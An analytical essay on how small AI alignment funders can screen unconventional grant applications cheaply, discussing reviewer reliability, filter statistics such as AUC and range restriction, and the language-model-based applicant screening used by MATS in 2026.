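# Cheap screening filters for unconventional alignment research applications

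## Why small funders screen instead of reviewing everything in full

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems more capable than today's. Companies, governments and large foundations pay for most of this work. A few small funds also support individuals and new groups, mostly with grants of a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars. Several of these funds accept applications from anyone, and some of those applications fall outside the lines of research that the funds' staff know how to judge.

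A hypothetical applicant, a retired control engineer with no publications on AI and no contacts in the field, asks for $60,000 to spend a year on a new theory of alignment. He attaches forty pages containing eleven terms he coined, two theorems with sketched proofs, and no experiments. His central claim is that a system that meets a condition he calls "closure" cannot come to deceive its operators, however capable it gets. The writing is competent and nothing in it is plainly wrong. After half an hour, a good reader would still not know whether it was a discovery, an old idea under new names, or nonsense.

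An unconventional proposal falls outside the established lines of alignment research. It is often theoretical and often comes from someone without a track record in the field.

### What a full review would take

In a full review, one or more qualified people read the proposal closely, and they usually also check references, interview the applicant or send written questions. For the engineer's forty pages, the reader first has to translate the private vocabulary into standard terms to find out whether "closure" already exists in the literature under another name. The reader then checks the proofs for a hidden assumption that contains the conclusion, and considers whether the theorem, if true, applies to any system that a company could train.

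Fully reviewing a 40-page application takes about thirty hours, according to a rough estimate that isn't based on measurements. At fifteen minutes a page, one reader needs ten hours, and a second, independent reader needs ten more. Searching for earlier work, sending the applicant questions, holding a call and writing a verdict take about another ten.

Few people could review these applications in full and do it well. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which backed small and speculative projects from 2017, had trouble finding people who could. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) listed deep technical knowledge, particularly of alignment, first among the qualities the fund needed in its next chair. Zhang, one of the fund's managers, thought he was only an okay fit because his own technical understanding wasn't deep enough. In the same thread, a grantmaker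 at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, wrote that it had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. Other funders have since built large programs, so the shortage may have eased. But in August 2026, Caleb Parikh, LTFF's last head, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of prior experience, and so find it hard to become confident in promising ideas that others overlook or look down on.

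In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose "agent foundations" research was mathematical theory about idealised reasoning systems, far from mainstream machine learning. Staff found the work "especially difficult to evaluate", so they set up an extensive review of five papers or results that MIRI had picked as its best. The review left them with strong reservations, but they recommended $500,000 in light of other considerations. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years and recalled that it had limited the first grant partly because staff had difficulty judging the technical quality of the research. MIRI was an established organisation with several papers to send out for review, whereas the engineer has only one manuscript.

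### Why the usual evidence is missing

A funder reviewing an ordinary machine learning proposal can avoid most of this work. It can check the applicant's publications, which other specialists have already refereed, and scores on a benchmark, a standard test that anyone can rerun. It can also call a former supervisor. But the engineer has published nothing on the subject, and his theory makes no predictions that an existing benchmark could test. His references can vouch for his honesty and his work on bridges, but they can't vouch for his theorem.

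That leaves the argument itself, and qualified people judge such arguments differently. Zhang described research projects that excited one LTFF manager but that others considered useless for the fund's purpose. Managers also disagreed about how much weight to give to outside signs, such as useful past work or endorsements, when none of them believed in the idea on its merits. An applicant with no outside signs has to persuade someone at the fund with the idea alone. One manager in the same discussion, asked about research on the nature of philosophical progress, did not know how anyone could tell whether a person was making headway on it. The questioner answered that a funder could reason through the ideas itself or defer to someone else's judgement, and that no less subjective method existed. Much alignment theory is easier to check because it is possible to verify a proof, but whether the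 proof addresses the right problem is often just as hard to settle.

Funding an empty theory and rejecting a sound one are both harmful mistakes. If the fund pays for an empty theory, it wastes $60,000 and a year of the engineer's life, and someone will probably have to read a renewal request. Judging the manuscript also takes time, mostly from people who could be doing alignment research themselves.

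If the fund declines and the theory was sound, the loss may be much larger, and nobody is likely to notice it. EA Funds, the grantmaking organisation that housed LTFF, expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and a rare success to make up for the rest. On that view, missing one success is worse than wasting many grants. This doesn't mean a fund should approve every manuscript it can't refute. A million dollars would pay for sixteen grants of the size the engineer wants, and a fund that spent its million that way would have nothing left for a later applicant with a better idea.

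### The load on a small fund

In 2020 LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Most of the people deciding on grants had other jobs and worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. One manager estimated in Zhang's thread that the whole effort came to around 1.5 full-time equivalents.

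At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 2,700 hours, or roughly three for each of the 878 applications, including correspondence and discussion. A thirty-hour review of the engineer's theory would take the time available for ten applications. Reviewing every application at that depth would have required about fifteen full-time people and, with more than three applications per grant, a hundred hours of review for every grant made. LTFF's grants were small. EA Funds counts more than 820 of them between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Assuming an expert hour costs $100, which is probably low, the fund would have spent about $10,000 on review for each $43,000 it gave away.

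This strain delayed responses to applicants. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, while the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which suggests that a minority waited very long. Proposals that nobody on the team felt able to judge seem likely to be among them, though the two figures alone can't confirm it. Delays are harmful because applicants who can't wait take safer jobs.

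LTFF managed its workload by limiting how many people reviewed each application. According to one manager in the 2023 thread, only one manager evaluated each application in the vast majority of cases, and the chair then gave it a sanity check. Another said that two or three people usually evaluated an application, with more looking at large grants and those close to the funding threshold. Someone had to decide quickly which applications were close, which was itself an informal screen. A cheap filter is any step that lets a funder decide who gets further attention with much less effort than a full review.

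Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs a small general-purpose grants program, has been unusually open about what this rationing loses. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he reported 654 applications and 42 grants, and told rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas. He had passed over some because his team couldn't evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable. He also said a few applicants were suffering from "LLM psychosis", a loose name for delusions that develop in long conversations with a chatbot. His program covers everything from maize genetics to kidney donation, so his figures are weak evidence about alignment theory in particular. Still, an evaluator who opens the engineer's forty pages today also has to consider LLM psychosis as a possible explanation, which is hard to rule out in a quick read.

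### Who funds such work now

LTFF is closing. Parikh gave several reasons: the managers had other work they considered more valuable, many other funders had entered AI safety since 2017, and the unusual grants he was most excited about created legal and reputational risk for the fund's parent organisation. The old managers will direct about three-quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million, to existing applicants and similar projects. The rest will help start a successor.

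That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which launched on 11 August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). EA Funds says the fund accepts applications from individuals and new organisations at any time, typically makes grants below $150,000, and has a seed budget of about $1 million. Its team consists of a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and an associate he was still hiring at the launch. EA Funds declined to promise a response time until it was confident of meeting one. It promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early October. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the fund as not yet evaluated. It is therefore unknown how many applications the fund gets and how it sorts them.

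Several of the former managers have moved to other grantmaking. Parikh runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and advises the new one. Oliver Habryka launched a platform where donors can follow the recommendations of evaluators they trust, and Parikh is one of the evaluators. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026.

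The platform has much more money than LTFF had, but it also screens. Staff read every application on arrival and attach ratings of one to five stars, topic tags and a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Evaluators then need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 in each later round, and they may ignore anything outside their expertise. Habryka dropped any requirement that each application get a comprehensive evaluation. Under such a requirement, an evaluator who spread 30 hours evenly over a thousand applications would have less than two minutes for each.

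Other funders in the niche ration in their own ways:

- Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* program, with grants from $10,000 to over $300,000, sends only strong submissions to its technical advisors and aims to decide within eight weeks of a deadline.
- Manifund hands budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who choose for themselves; Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 of them and 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in all.
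- At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an applicant must first win a small "speculation grant" to be guaranteed consideration in the main round.

### How a large program does it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. The project comes about as close to full review as any open call in the field. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the procedure for the first round, in 2025.

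They began with an eligibility statement and an expression of interest. The latter had room for 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timeline and 200 on the budget, along with the team's five most relevant research outputs. Assessors judged it on five criteria:

- relevance to the project's research priorities
- feasibility within the time and budget
- innovation beyond incremental improvement
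- actionability, meaning tangible outputs and a route to their use
- the team's ability to deliver, including its expertise and track record

AISI scheduled one week for this stage. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to turn their sketches into full proposals with detailed budgets, with help from an assigned Research Sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own standards. AISI allowed three to five weeks for the decision, so a successful applicant would wait up to ten weeks from the first deadline.

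More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions. Assessors shortlisted 101 and the coalition funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Even with £27 million available by the end, only about one applicant in eight got a full review. Assessors rejected the rest based on about 1,200 words and a list of publications.

The engineer would probably not have got that far. The eligibility statement had boxes for academic institutions, registered non-profits and companies, but none for a private person. If he had set up a company, he would still have had no research outputs or track record to show. AISI was quite willing to fund unfamiliar theory. Its grantees include economists from Yale and MIT who apply the mathematics of incentives to AI, but an assessor could check their careers in a minute. He also can't try again soon. AISI had announced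 another round for the summer of 2026, but by August, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely that year.

### Six cheaper filters

A small fund that wants to give the engineer a fair hearing without spending thirty hours on him has six main options. They are listed roughly in order of the total time and money they take from the fund and the applicant, although a long paid trial can cost more than a small grant.

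1. The funder has a language model read the proposal first and produce a summary, a list of weaknesses or a score.
2. The funder asks the applicant to answer a known objection, a published difficulty that has defeated earlier proposals of the same kind.
3. The applicant posts a public write-up, and the funder reads what knowledgeable strangers make of it.
4. The applicant does a work test, a task of some hours that resembles the real research, or a paid trial lasting weeks or months.
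5. The funder makes a test grant, typically of a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, mainly to learn whether a larger one is justified.
6. The funder refers the applicant to a program with its own selection process, such as MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors for about three months, or AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program in which accepted project leads recruit teams to work on their proposals.

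## How to tell whether a cheap filter works

A filter can fail by stopping a worthwhile application or by passing a weak one, so a fund needs two numbers to evaluate it. Sensitivity is the share of worthwhile applications that the filter passes, and specificity is the share of weak applications that it stops. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because if only 5 of 200 applications are worth funding, a fund that rejects all 200 without reading them makes the right decision 97.5% of the time.

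In that invented round of 200, the base rate, or the share of all applications that are worth funding, is 2.5%. Nobody knows the real figure for unconventional alignment proposals. LTFF approved about 30% of its applications in the year to March 2023, but those included proposals of every kind, and approval doesn't prove that a project was worthwhile.

Suppose 5 of 200 applications are worthwhile, and a filter that takes half an hour per application has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8. It passes 4 of the 5 worthwhile applications and 39 of the 195 weak ones. Its precision, the share of passed applications that are worthwhile, is only 9%, because weak applications outnumber worthwhile ones 39 to 1 and the filter passes a fifth of them. If 20 of the 200 had been worthwhile, the same filter would have passed 16 worthwhile and 36 weak applications, and its precision would have been 31%.

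The filter is still very useful. If a full review takes eight hours on average, since most applications are shorter than the engineer's forty pages, reviewing everything would take 1,600 hours. Filtering first takes 100 hours, and reviewing the 43 applications that pass takes another 344, for a total of 444. The fund saves 1,156 hours and loses one worthwhile application.

A small fund doesn't have 1,600 hours, though, so a lottery is a fairer comparison. In 444 hours, the fund could fully review 55 random applications, which would include 1.4 worthwhile ones on average, while the filter yields 4.

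### Using two filters

The fund could add a second filter of the same quality and cost, and review only the applications that pass both. If the two filters err independently, the second keeps 80% of the 4 worthwhile survivors and stops 80% of the 39 weak ones, leaving an average of 3.2 worthwhile applications and 7.8 weak ones. If the fund instead reviewed every application that passed either filter, it would lose almost no worthwhile ones, but its reviewers would read many more weak ones.

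| Arrangement | Worthwhile applications reviewed | Weak applications reviewed | Precision | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5 | 195 | 2.5% | 1,600 |
| One filter | 4 | 39 | 9% | 444 |
| Must pass both filters | 3.2 | 7.8 | 29% | 210 |
| May pass either filter | 4.8 | 70.2 | 6% | 779 |

Real filters rarely make independent errors. If a language model passes an empty theory because the prose is fluent, a busy person skimming it may too. Suppose the second filter still stops 80% of all weak applications but passes 60% of those that fooled the first. Then 23 weak applications reach the reviewers instead of 8, and precision drops to between 12% and 15%, depending on whether the filters also reject the same good applications. A second filter that always agreed with the first would add work without removing any more applications. Two filters work best when they test different things,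 such as the written argument and the applicant's ability to do a piece of research.

### From AUC to a decision

Many filters produce a score, and the fund has to choose a cut-off. Raising the cut-off rejects more weak applications but also more good ones. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen good application scores higher than a randomly chosen weak one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. MATS has measured AUCs for some of its own screening steps.

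To work out from an AUC how many good applications it will lose, a fund also needs to know or assume how the scores are distributed. We assume that the scores of weak applications follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of worthwhile ones follow the same curve shifted up by a distance *d*. We write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

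1. Draw one worthwhile and one weak application at random. The difference between their scores has mean *d* and variance 2, so the worthwhile one scores higher with probability Φ(*d*/√2). That probability is the AUC, which gives *d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC).
2. To let 20% of weak applications pass, the fund sets the cut-off at Φ⁻¹(0.8), or 0.84.
3. A worthwhile application then passes with probability Φ(*d* − 0.84).

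With an AUC of 0.63, *d* is 0.47 and the filter keeps Φ(−0.37), or about 35%, of the worthwhile applications. With an AUC of 0.82, *d* is 1.29 and it keeps Φ(0.45), or about 67%. The invented filter with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of 0.88. The same formulas can be used to calculate how many weak applications a fund must accept to keep nine out of ten good ones.

| AUC | Worthwhile applications that pass if 20% of weak ones do | Weak applications that pass if 90% of worthwhile ones do |
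|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.63 | 35% | 79% |
| 0.82 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.88 | 80% | 34% |

In the round of 200, a filter with an AUC of 0.63 would pass 39 weak applications and 1.8 worthwhile ones. If filtering takes half an hour per application, filtering and reviewing would take about 426 hours in total. A lottery would find 1.3 worthwhile applications in the same time. That gain hardly justifies half an hour of a person's time per application, though it might justify a few cents of computing. With an AUC of 0.82, the fund would find 3.4 worthwhile applications in about the same time.

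The calculation assumes that the scores of good and weak applications are equally spread out, which is doubtful for unconventional proposals because some good ones will look strange and score very low. If good applications' scores were twice as spread out as weak ones', a filter with an AUC of 0.82 would have to pass 70% of weak applications, rather than 49%, to keep nine out of ten good ones. A fund that worries about losing good ideas should check how many good applications ranked near the bottom, because the AUC alone doesn't show this.

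### What a fund can't see from its own grants

To measure any of these numbers, a fund has to find out which applications were good, and it usually learns this only for the ones it funded. This creates a problem called range restriction, where a correlation weakens because the data include only people who already passed a selection.

Suppose a filter's score correlates at 0.5 with the quality of later research across all applicants. A fund accepts the top 20% by score and follows them for three years. Their scores have only 47% of the original spread, so luck and other qualities explain more of the differences in their research. If *r* is the full correlation and *u* is the remaining share of the spread, the correlation among those accepted is *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²), here about 0.26. The fund might conclude that its filter was nearly useless and abandon it. Since it has scores for everyone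 who applied, it could instead use the formula in reverse to estimate the full correlation. But that works only if quality rises with score along the same straight line among low-scoring applicants, and a strange but excellent proposal near the bottom breaks that pattern.

A fund can just as easily overestimate its filter by looking only at the people it funded. If most of them did good work, the filter has high precision. But its sensitivity depends on false negatives, the worthwhile applications it rejected, and the fund won't see those unless someone tracks what the rejected applicants go on to do.

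Looking up rejected applicants some years later helps only a little, because funding changes what people produce. *Does peer review choose the best science?* examined 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded from 1980 to 2008. It left out unfunded applications because a gap between funded and unfunded researchers could have come from the funding rather than the reviewers' judgement.

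The remedy is to give a random few percent of the rejected applications a full review, fund any that the reviewers approve, and track them alongside the other grantees. The reviewers shouldn't know which applications the filter rejected. In the example, the filter rejects 157 applications, so auditing 5% of them would add about eight reviews, or 64 hours.

When worthwhile applications are very rare, this kind of audit takes many rounds to show whether the filter works. Eight random rejects have only a 5% chance of including the one good application that the filter missed. If a fund audits 60 rejects over several rounds and finds nothing worthwhile, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of rejects are worthwhile. That could still mean seven or eight missed applications per round, which is more than the total number of good ones. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300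 audits that find nothing worthwhile, or nearly forty rounds.

Audits reveal a badly broken filter much faster. If 20 of the 200 applications were worthwhile and the filter stopped 16 of them, eight random audits would find at least one of those 16 in more than half of all rounds. Funds can also learn more from each audit. Those that use the same filter can pool their results, and reviewers can give a graded score instead of a yes or no, so that even a disappointing application adds information. A fund might also sample more heavily just below the cut-off and weight the results to correct for it, but it should still audit some applications from the very bottom, where the filter may have ranked strange proposals.

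### Hurdles that cost the applicant something

Answering an objection, publishing a write-up and doing a work test all take effort from the applicant. Economists call such an action a costly signal if it helps reviewers tell strong applicants from weak ones because the weak ones find it harder.

Applicants will attempt a screening task if they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. Suppose every applicant values a place in full review at $1,000 and an hour of their time at $40. If a task takes a strong applicant ten hours and a weak one forty, it costs them $400 and $1,600. Only the strong applicant does it, so the fund can tell them apart before reading anything they submit. But if the task takes both of them twenty hours, both do it, and if it takes both thirty, neither does, so the fund can't tell them apart in either case. In practice, people value their hours differently, so a task that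 is equally hard for everyone mostly removes applicants with demanding jobs or small children.

Willingness to work is an especially poor sign of quality when an applicant is sincerely mistaken. Someone who wrongly believes he has solved alignment will think being heard is worth far more than $1,000, and he may happily spend forty hours on the task. The engineer is retired, so he has plenty of time whether or not his theory is sound. Unconventional proposals therefore need a test that applicants can't pass through effort alone. A written task also loses its value if a chatbot can produce a passable answer in a minute, because then anyone can complete it with almost no effort.

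The applicants' time matters too, even though it doesn't appear in the fund's budget. If each of 200 applicants spends ten hours on a hurdle, they spend 2,000 hours in total, more than the 1,600 hours the fund would have needed to review everything. The 157 people it then rejects account for 1,570 of those hours. Some of that time may be useful to them, for example if answering an objection improves their theory. But if the fund puts the hurdle after a quick first filter, so that only 43 people face it, the total falls to 430 hours.

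### How reliable a full review is

The examples above assumed that full review correctly identifies worthwhile applications. Research on grant review at other funders, mostly in medicine, gives reasons to doubt that. None of it covers alignment theory, so it applies here only by analogy.

Researchers measure agreement between reviewers as reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals rather than from who reviewed them or from chance. Reliability ranges from 0, where the scores carry no information about which proposal is better, to 1, where every reviewer gives the same proposal the same score.

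The best-known result comes from a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, who closely imitated NIH review by having 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, with two to four reviewers for each. They estimated the reliability of a single review at zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). The reviewers also didn't agree in their written critiques or in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Discussion seemed to help reviewers agree within a panel, but each panel settled on its own answer. In slides on this research that NIH (2017) posted, agreement on a scale where 0 is chance rose from 0.08 between individual reviewers to 0.67 within panels after discussion, while agreement between panels after discussion was −0.05.

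NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in the 2018 experiment, so their range of quality was severely restricted. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) instead examined complete ranges of submissions, with 2,076 applications to NIH and 72 to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and found reliability above 0.6. When the analysis kept only the top applications from the same data, reliability estimates of zero became quite likely. The 2018 experiment therefore shows how hard it is to rank strong proposals against each other, but it isn't evidence that reviewers can't separate strong proposals from poor ones.

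Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviews for each. They estimated that the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 takes twelve reviewers. NIH eventually funded all of these proposals, although half were early versions that it had turned down, so these reliability estimates are probably too low for an open call.

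Reviewers in that study agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count publications and past grants. They agreed much less about a proposal's significance, and it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to rate it with a reliability of 0.5. This puts the engineer at a disadvantage, because his case depends entirely on whether his idea matters.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, draws on 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

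Hesselberg and colleagues found little evidence that using more expert or better-calibrated reviewers would reduce disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than others. Consistent strictness or leniency accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so correcting for it would change little. Most of the disagreement came from particular applications and from how particular reviewers read them.

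We can use these figures to estimate how many good applications a full review finds. The estimate uses a normal model, a single-review reliability of 0.25, and the generous assumption that whatever reviewers agree on is the proposal's true quality. A fund that picks the top 20% of applications by one reviewer's score would then catch about 64% of the best 2.5%, or about 86% if it averages three reviewers' scores. One expert who spends eight hours on an application may therefore do worse than the hypothetical half-hour filter with its sensitivity of 0.8, which suggests that 0.8 was optimistic for a filter.

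Low reliability also limits how well any filter can seem to perform. With a reliability of 0.25, even a filter that measured the true quality of every proposal perfectly would correlate at only 0.5, the square root of 0.25, with one reviewer's score. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes the same general point about language models, that disagreement among reviewers limits how closely any other method can match them. A fund that tests a filter against a single reviewer's scores may mistake noise in those scores for errors by the filter.

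Reviewers seem better at recognising poor applications than excellent ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap comes from where the funding line was, which left a much narrower range of fundable scores. Still, the result fits with the 2018 experiment and suggests that a fund should expect a cheap filter to remove obviously weak applications, but shouldn't rely on it to identify the best ones.

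Peer review has a similar record in machine learning, which is closer to alignment than medicine is. According to *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024), the field's main conference, now called NeurIPS, sent 10% of its 2014 submissions to two independent committees. Their decisions agreed more often than chance, but little enough to surprise the community. A follow-up found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations among accepted papers. Those papers had already passed selection, so range restriction may again hide part of the relationship. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reports that studies of grants found little or no relationship between reviewers' rankings and later publications and citations.

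### Whether reviewers mark down new ideas

Noise can help or hurt any applicant. A bias against novelty would hurt unconventional ones in particular, and adding more reviewers wouldn't remove it.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested for this in a real call for research ideas on hormone-related diseases at a US medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them, giving 2,130 scores in total. To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team counted how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the published literature.

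The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), after adjusting for the topic, the author's publications, features of the text and who was scoring. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. Without any, the estimate was −0.25 with a standard error of 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjusted figure comes from only 689 of the scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly fifty proposals, which is few for such a long list of adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues reported that adding more adjustments generally made the penalty larger, as one would expect if other differences had been hiding it. They also acknowledged that the most novel proposals may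 really have been worse on average, since nobody observed their true quality.

Their other finding, that researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, has stronger support because they assigned the reviewers at random. Scores differed by about one point between the closest proposals and the most distant. The team attributed this to experts noticing more flaws. A fund that sends the engineer's theory to an alignment theorist and another proposal to a generalist shouldn't compare the two scores directly.

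Other evidence on novelty is mixed. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock assessments with varying risks and weaknesses, and found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. That would hurt novel proposals if they are also riskier. But Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined reviews at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences and found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic about them. Journal reviewers can check the results of finished work, though, while a funder has to judge a plan. The engineer's manuscript is somewhere in between, because reviewers can check the proofs but their importance is still uncertain.

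If reviewers do mark down new ideas, an audit of rejected applications might not reveal it, because the reviewers doing the audit would share the prejudice and agree with the filter. To guard against that, a fund would have to give money to a few rejected applicants despite lukewarm reviews and see what they produced, which is one use for a small test grant.

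## First-pass reading by language models

A language model can read every application before any person does, following the funder's written instructions. The engineer's forty pages might come to 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. At $5 per million tokens, one reading costs about 15 cents and takes none of his time. The fund's main expense is the staff time needed to write the instructions, test them on old applications and check the model's answers.

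The best documented case in alignment is the summer 2026 intake of MATS, which planned to match 120 fellows with 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Mentors work in streams, each with its own line of research, and each stream chooses its own fellows. Streams previously did most of the sorting, but in 2026 language models graded the applicants centrally, and those grades largely determined which applicants the mentors would see.

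### How MATS sorted 2,200 applications

MATS (2026) describes a process with three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as Empirical or Theory. A language model rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It also recommended for or against each applicant for particular streams.
2. Language models graded the remaining applicants against rubrics, or written scoring guides. For the Empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a composite score and used it as the gate to the final stage.
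3. Applicants applied to specific streams. Mentors interviewed or tested some of them and ranked those they wanted, and MATS made its offers from the rankings.

The numbers at each stage come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Applicants could choose several tracks, so some who chose Theory may have received their offers from empirical streams.

| Stage | All applicants | Chose the Theory track |
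|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 687 |
| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 600 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 36 |

The opening screen stopped only about one applicant in ten. Far more, 1,187 people, dropped out between the second and third stages, where the composite did most of the work. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula:

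- Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance multiplier is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want to join, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The composite runs from 0 to 4. Suppose each grade also runs from 0 to 4, and two applicants both get a 4 for research skills and a 3 for everything else. The one with directly relevant experience scores 3.5 and the one from a distant field scores 2.7. The 0.8 difference is larger than the gap between the average applicant in the final stage, at 2.46, and the average reject, at 1.78. In effect, a researcher from a distant field with a research grade of 4 gets the same credit for research skills as a middling one with directly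 relevant experience and a grade of 2.4.

This rule would put the engineer at a disadvantage in any program that used it. His career is far from what most streams do, and mathematics, which might be his strength, makes up only 7% of the composite. But MATS used the formula for empirical applicants, and he would have applied for Theory, so this example shows what a relevance rule does rather than how MATS would have scored him.

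In its public advice to applicants, MATS says the strongest candidates have a track record or competency relevant to their chosen stream. A relevance rule makes sense for a program whose fellows have about three months to contribute to a mentor's research, but it would defeat the purpose of a fund looking for ideas outside existing lines of research.

MATS set the weights and multipliers by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tried other multipliers, found that none raised the AUC by more than 0.01, and called the existing ones "essentially optimal". But it tried only values from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience, so it didn't test removing the penalty. It also judged the multipliers by how well they predicted the choices of existing streams, which naturally prefer people who have done similar work. Those choices can't show whether people from distant fields do worse research.

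According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants also had to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. An applicant with an unusual view of the risks scores badly even if that view is correct.

### Who published the analysis

These figures come from an unsigned website at a pages.dev address, where anyone can publish through the hosting company Cloudflare. MATS doesn't seem to have announced or endorsed the site, but it almost certainly came from inside MATS, because it uses application records and mentors' ratings from several cohorts. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* also credits someone called Sanyu with re-running part of the scoring on older applications, and MATS's staff page lists a Sanyu who runs the application process.

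A language model probably did much of the site's analysis and writing, since the site is marked "Generated 2026-05-10" and refers to CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. The site is best treated as an internal working document that outsiders can't check against the data.

The tables on MATS's site deserve more trust than the text. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* states that applicants in the bottom several tenths of the final-stage scores "essentially never get ranked", but its table shows that streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest. The site still recommends a hard cutoff at about the 30th to 40th percentile, which on those figures would have removed about a quarter of the people whom streams ranked. The text of *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* states that the share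 of applicants with bachelor's degrees grew, but the table shows that it fell from 44% to 35%. The site also gives the number of Empirical applicants who reached the final stage as 638 on one page and 791 on others.

### How well the scores predicted the streams' choices

MATS counted an applicant as a success if at least one stream ranked them. It found that the composite predicted success with an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 Empirical applicants and 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72) among the 791 in the final stage.

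The higher figure is partly circular. Streams ranked none of the other 892 applicants, so all of them count as weak applicants whom the composite was right to score low. Of the comparisons behind the whole-pool AUC, 58% are between one of those 892 and a ranked applicant. The two published AUCs imply that the composite got about 93% of these right, largely because it had decided who would reach the streams.

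The 0.68 is probably too low, because the gate had already narrowed the range of scores. Under the normal model used earlier, a filter with an AUC of 0.68 that passes 20% of weak applications keeps about 43% of the good ones, while one with an AUC of 0.82 keeps 67%. The composite's true AUC for predicting the streams' choices is probably between 0.68 and 0.82.

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 0 of the 892 rejected applicants. The count would also have been zero if MATS had tossed a coin for each applicant instead of using the composite, because rejected applicants never reached the stage where streams made their rankings. It therefore doesn't measure how many good applicants the gate rejected. The page counts 11 of the rejected applicants as having had some contact with a stream, but doesn't explain how.

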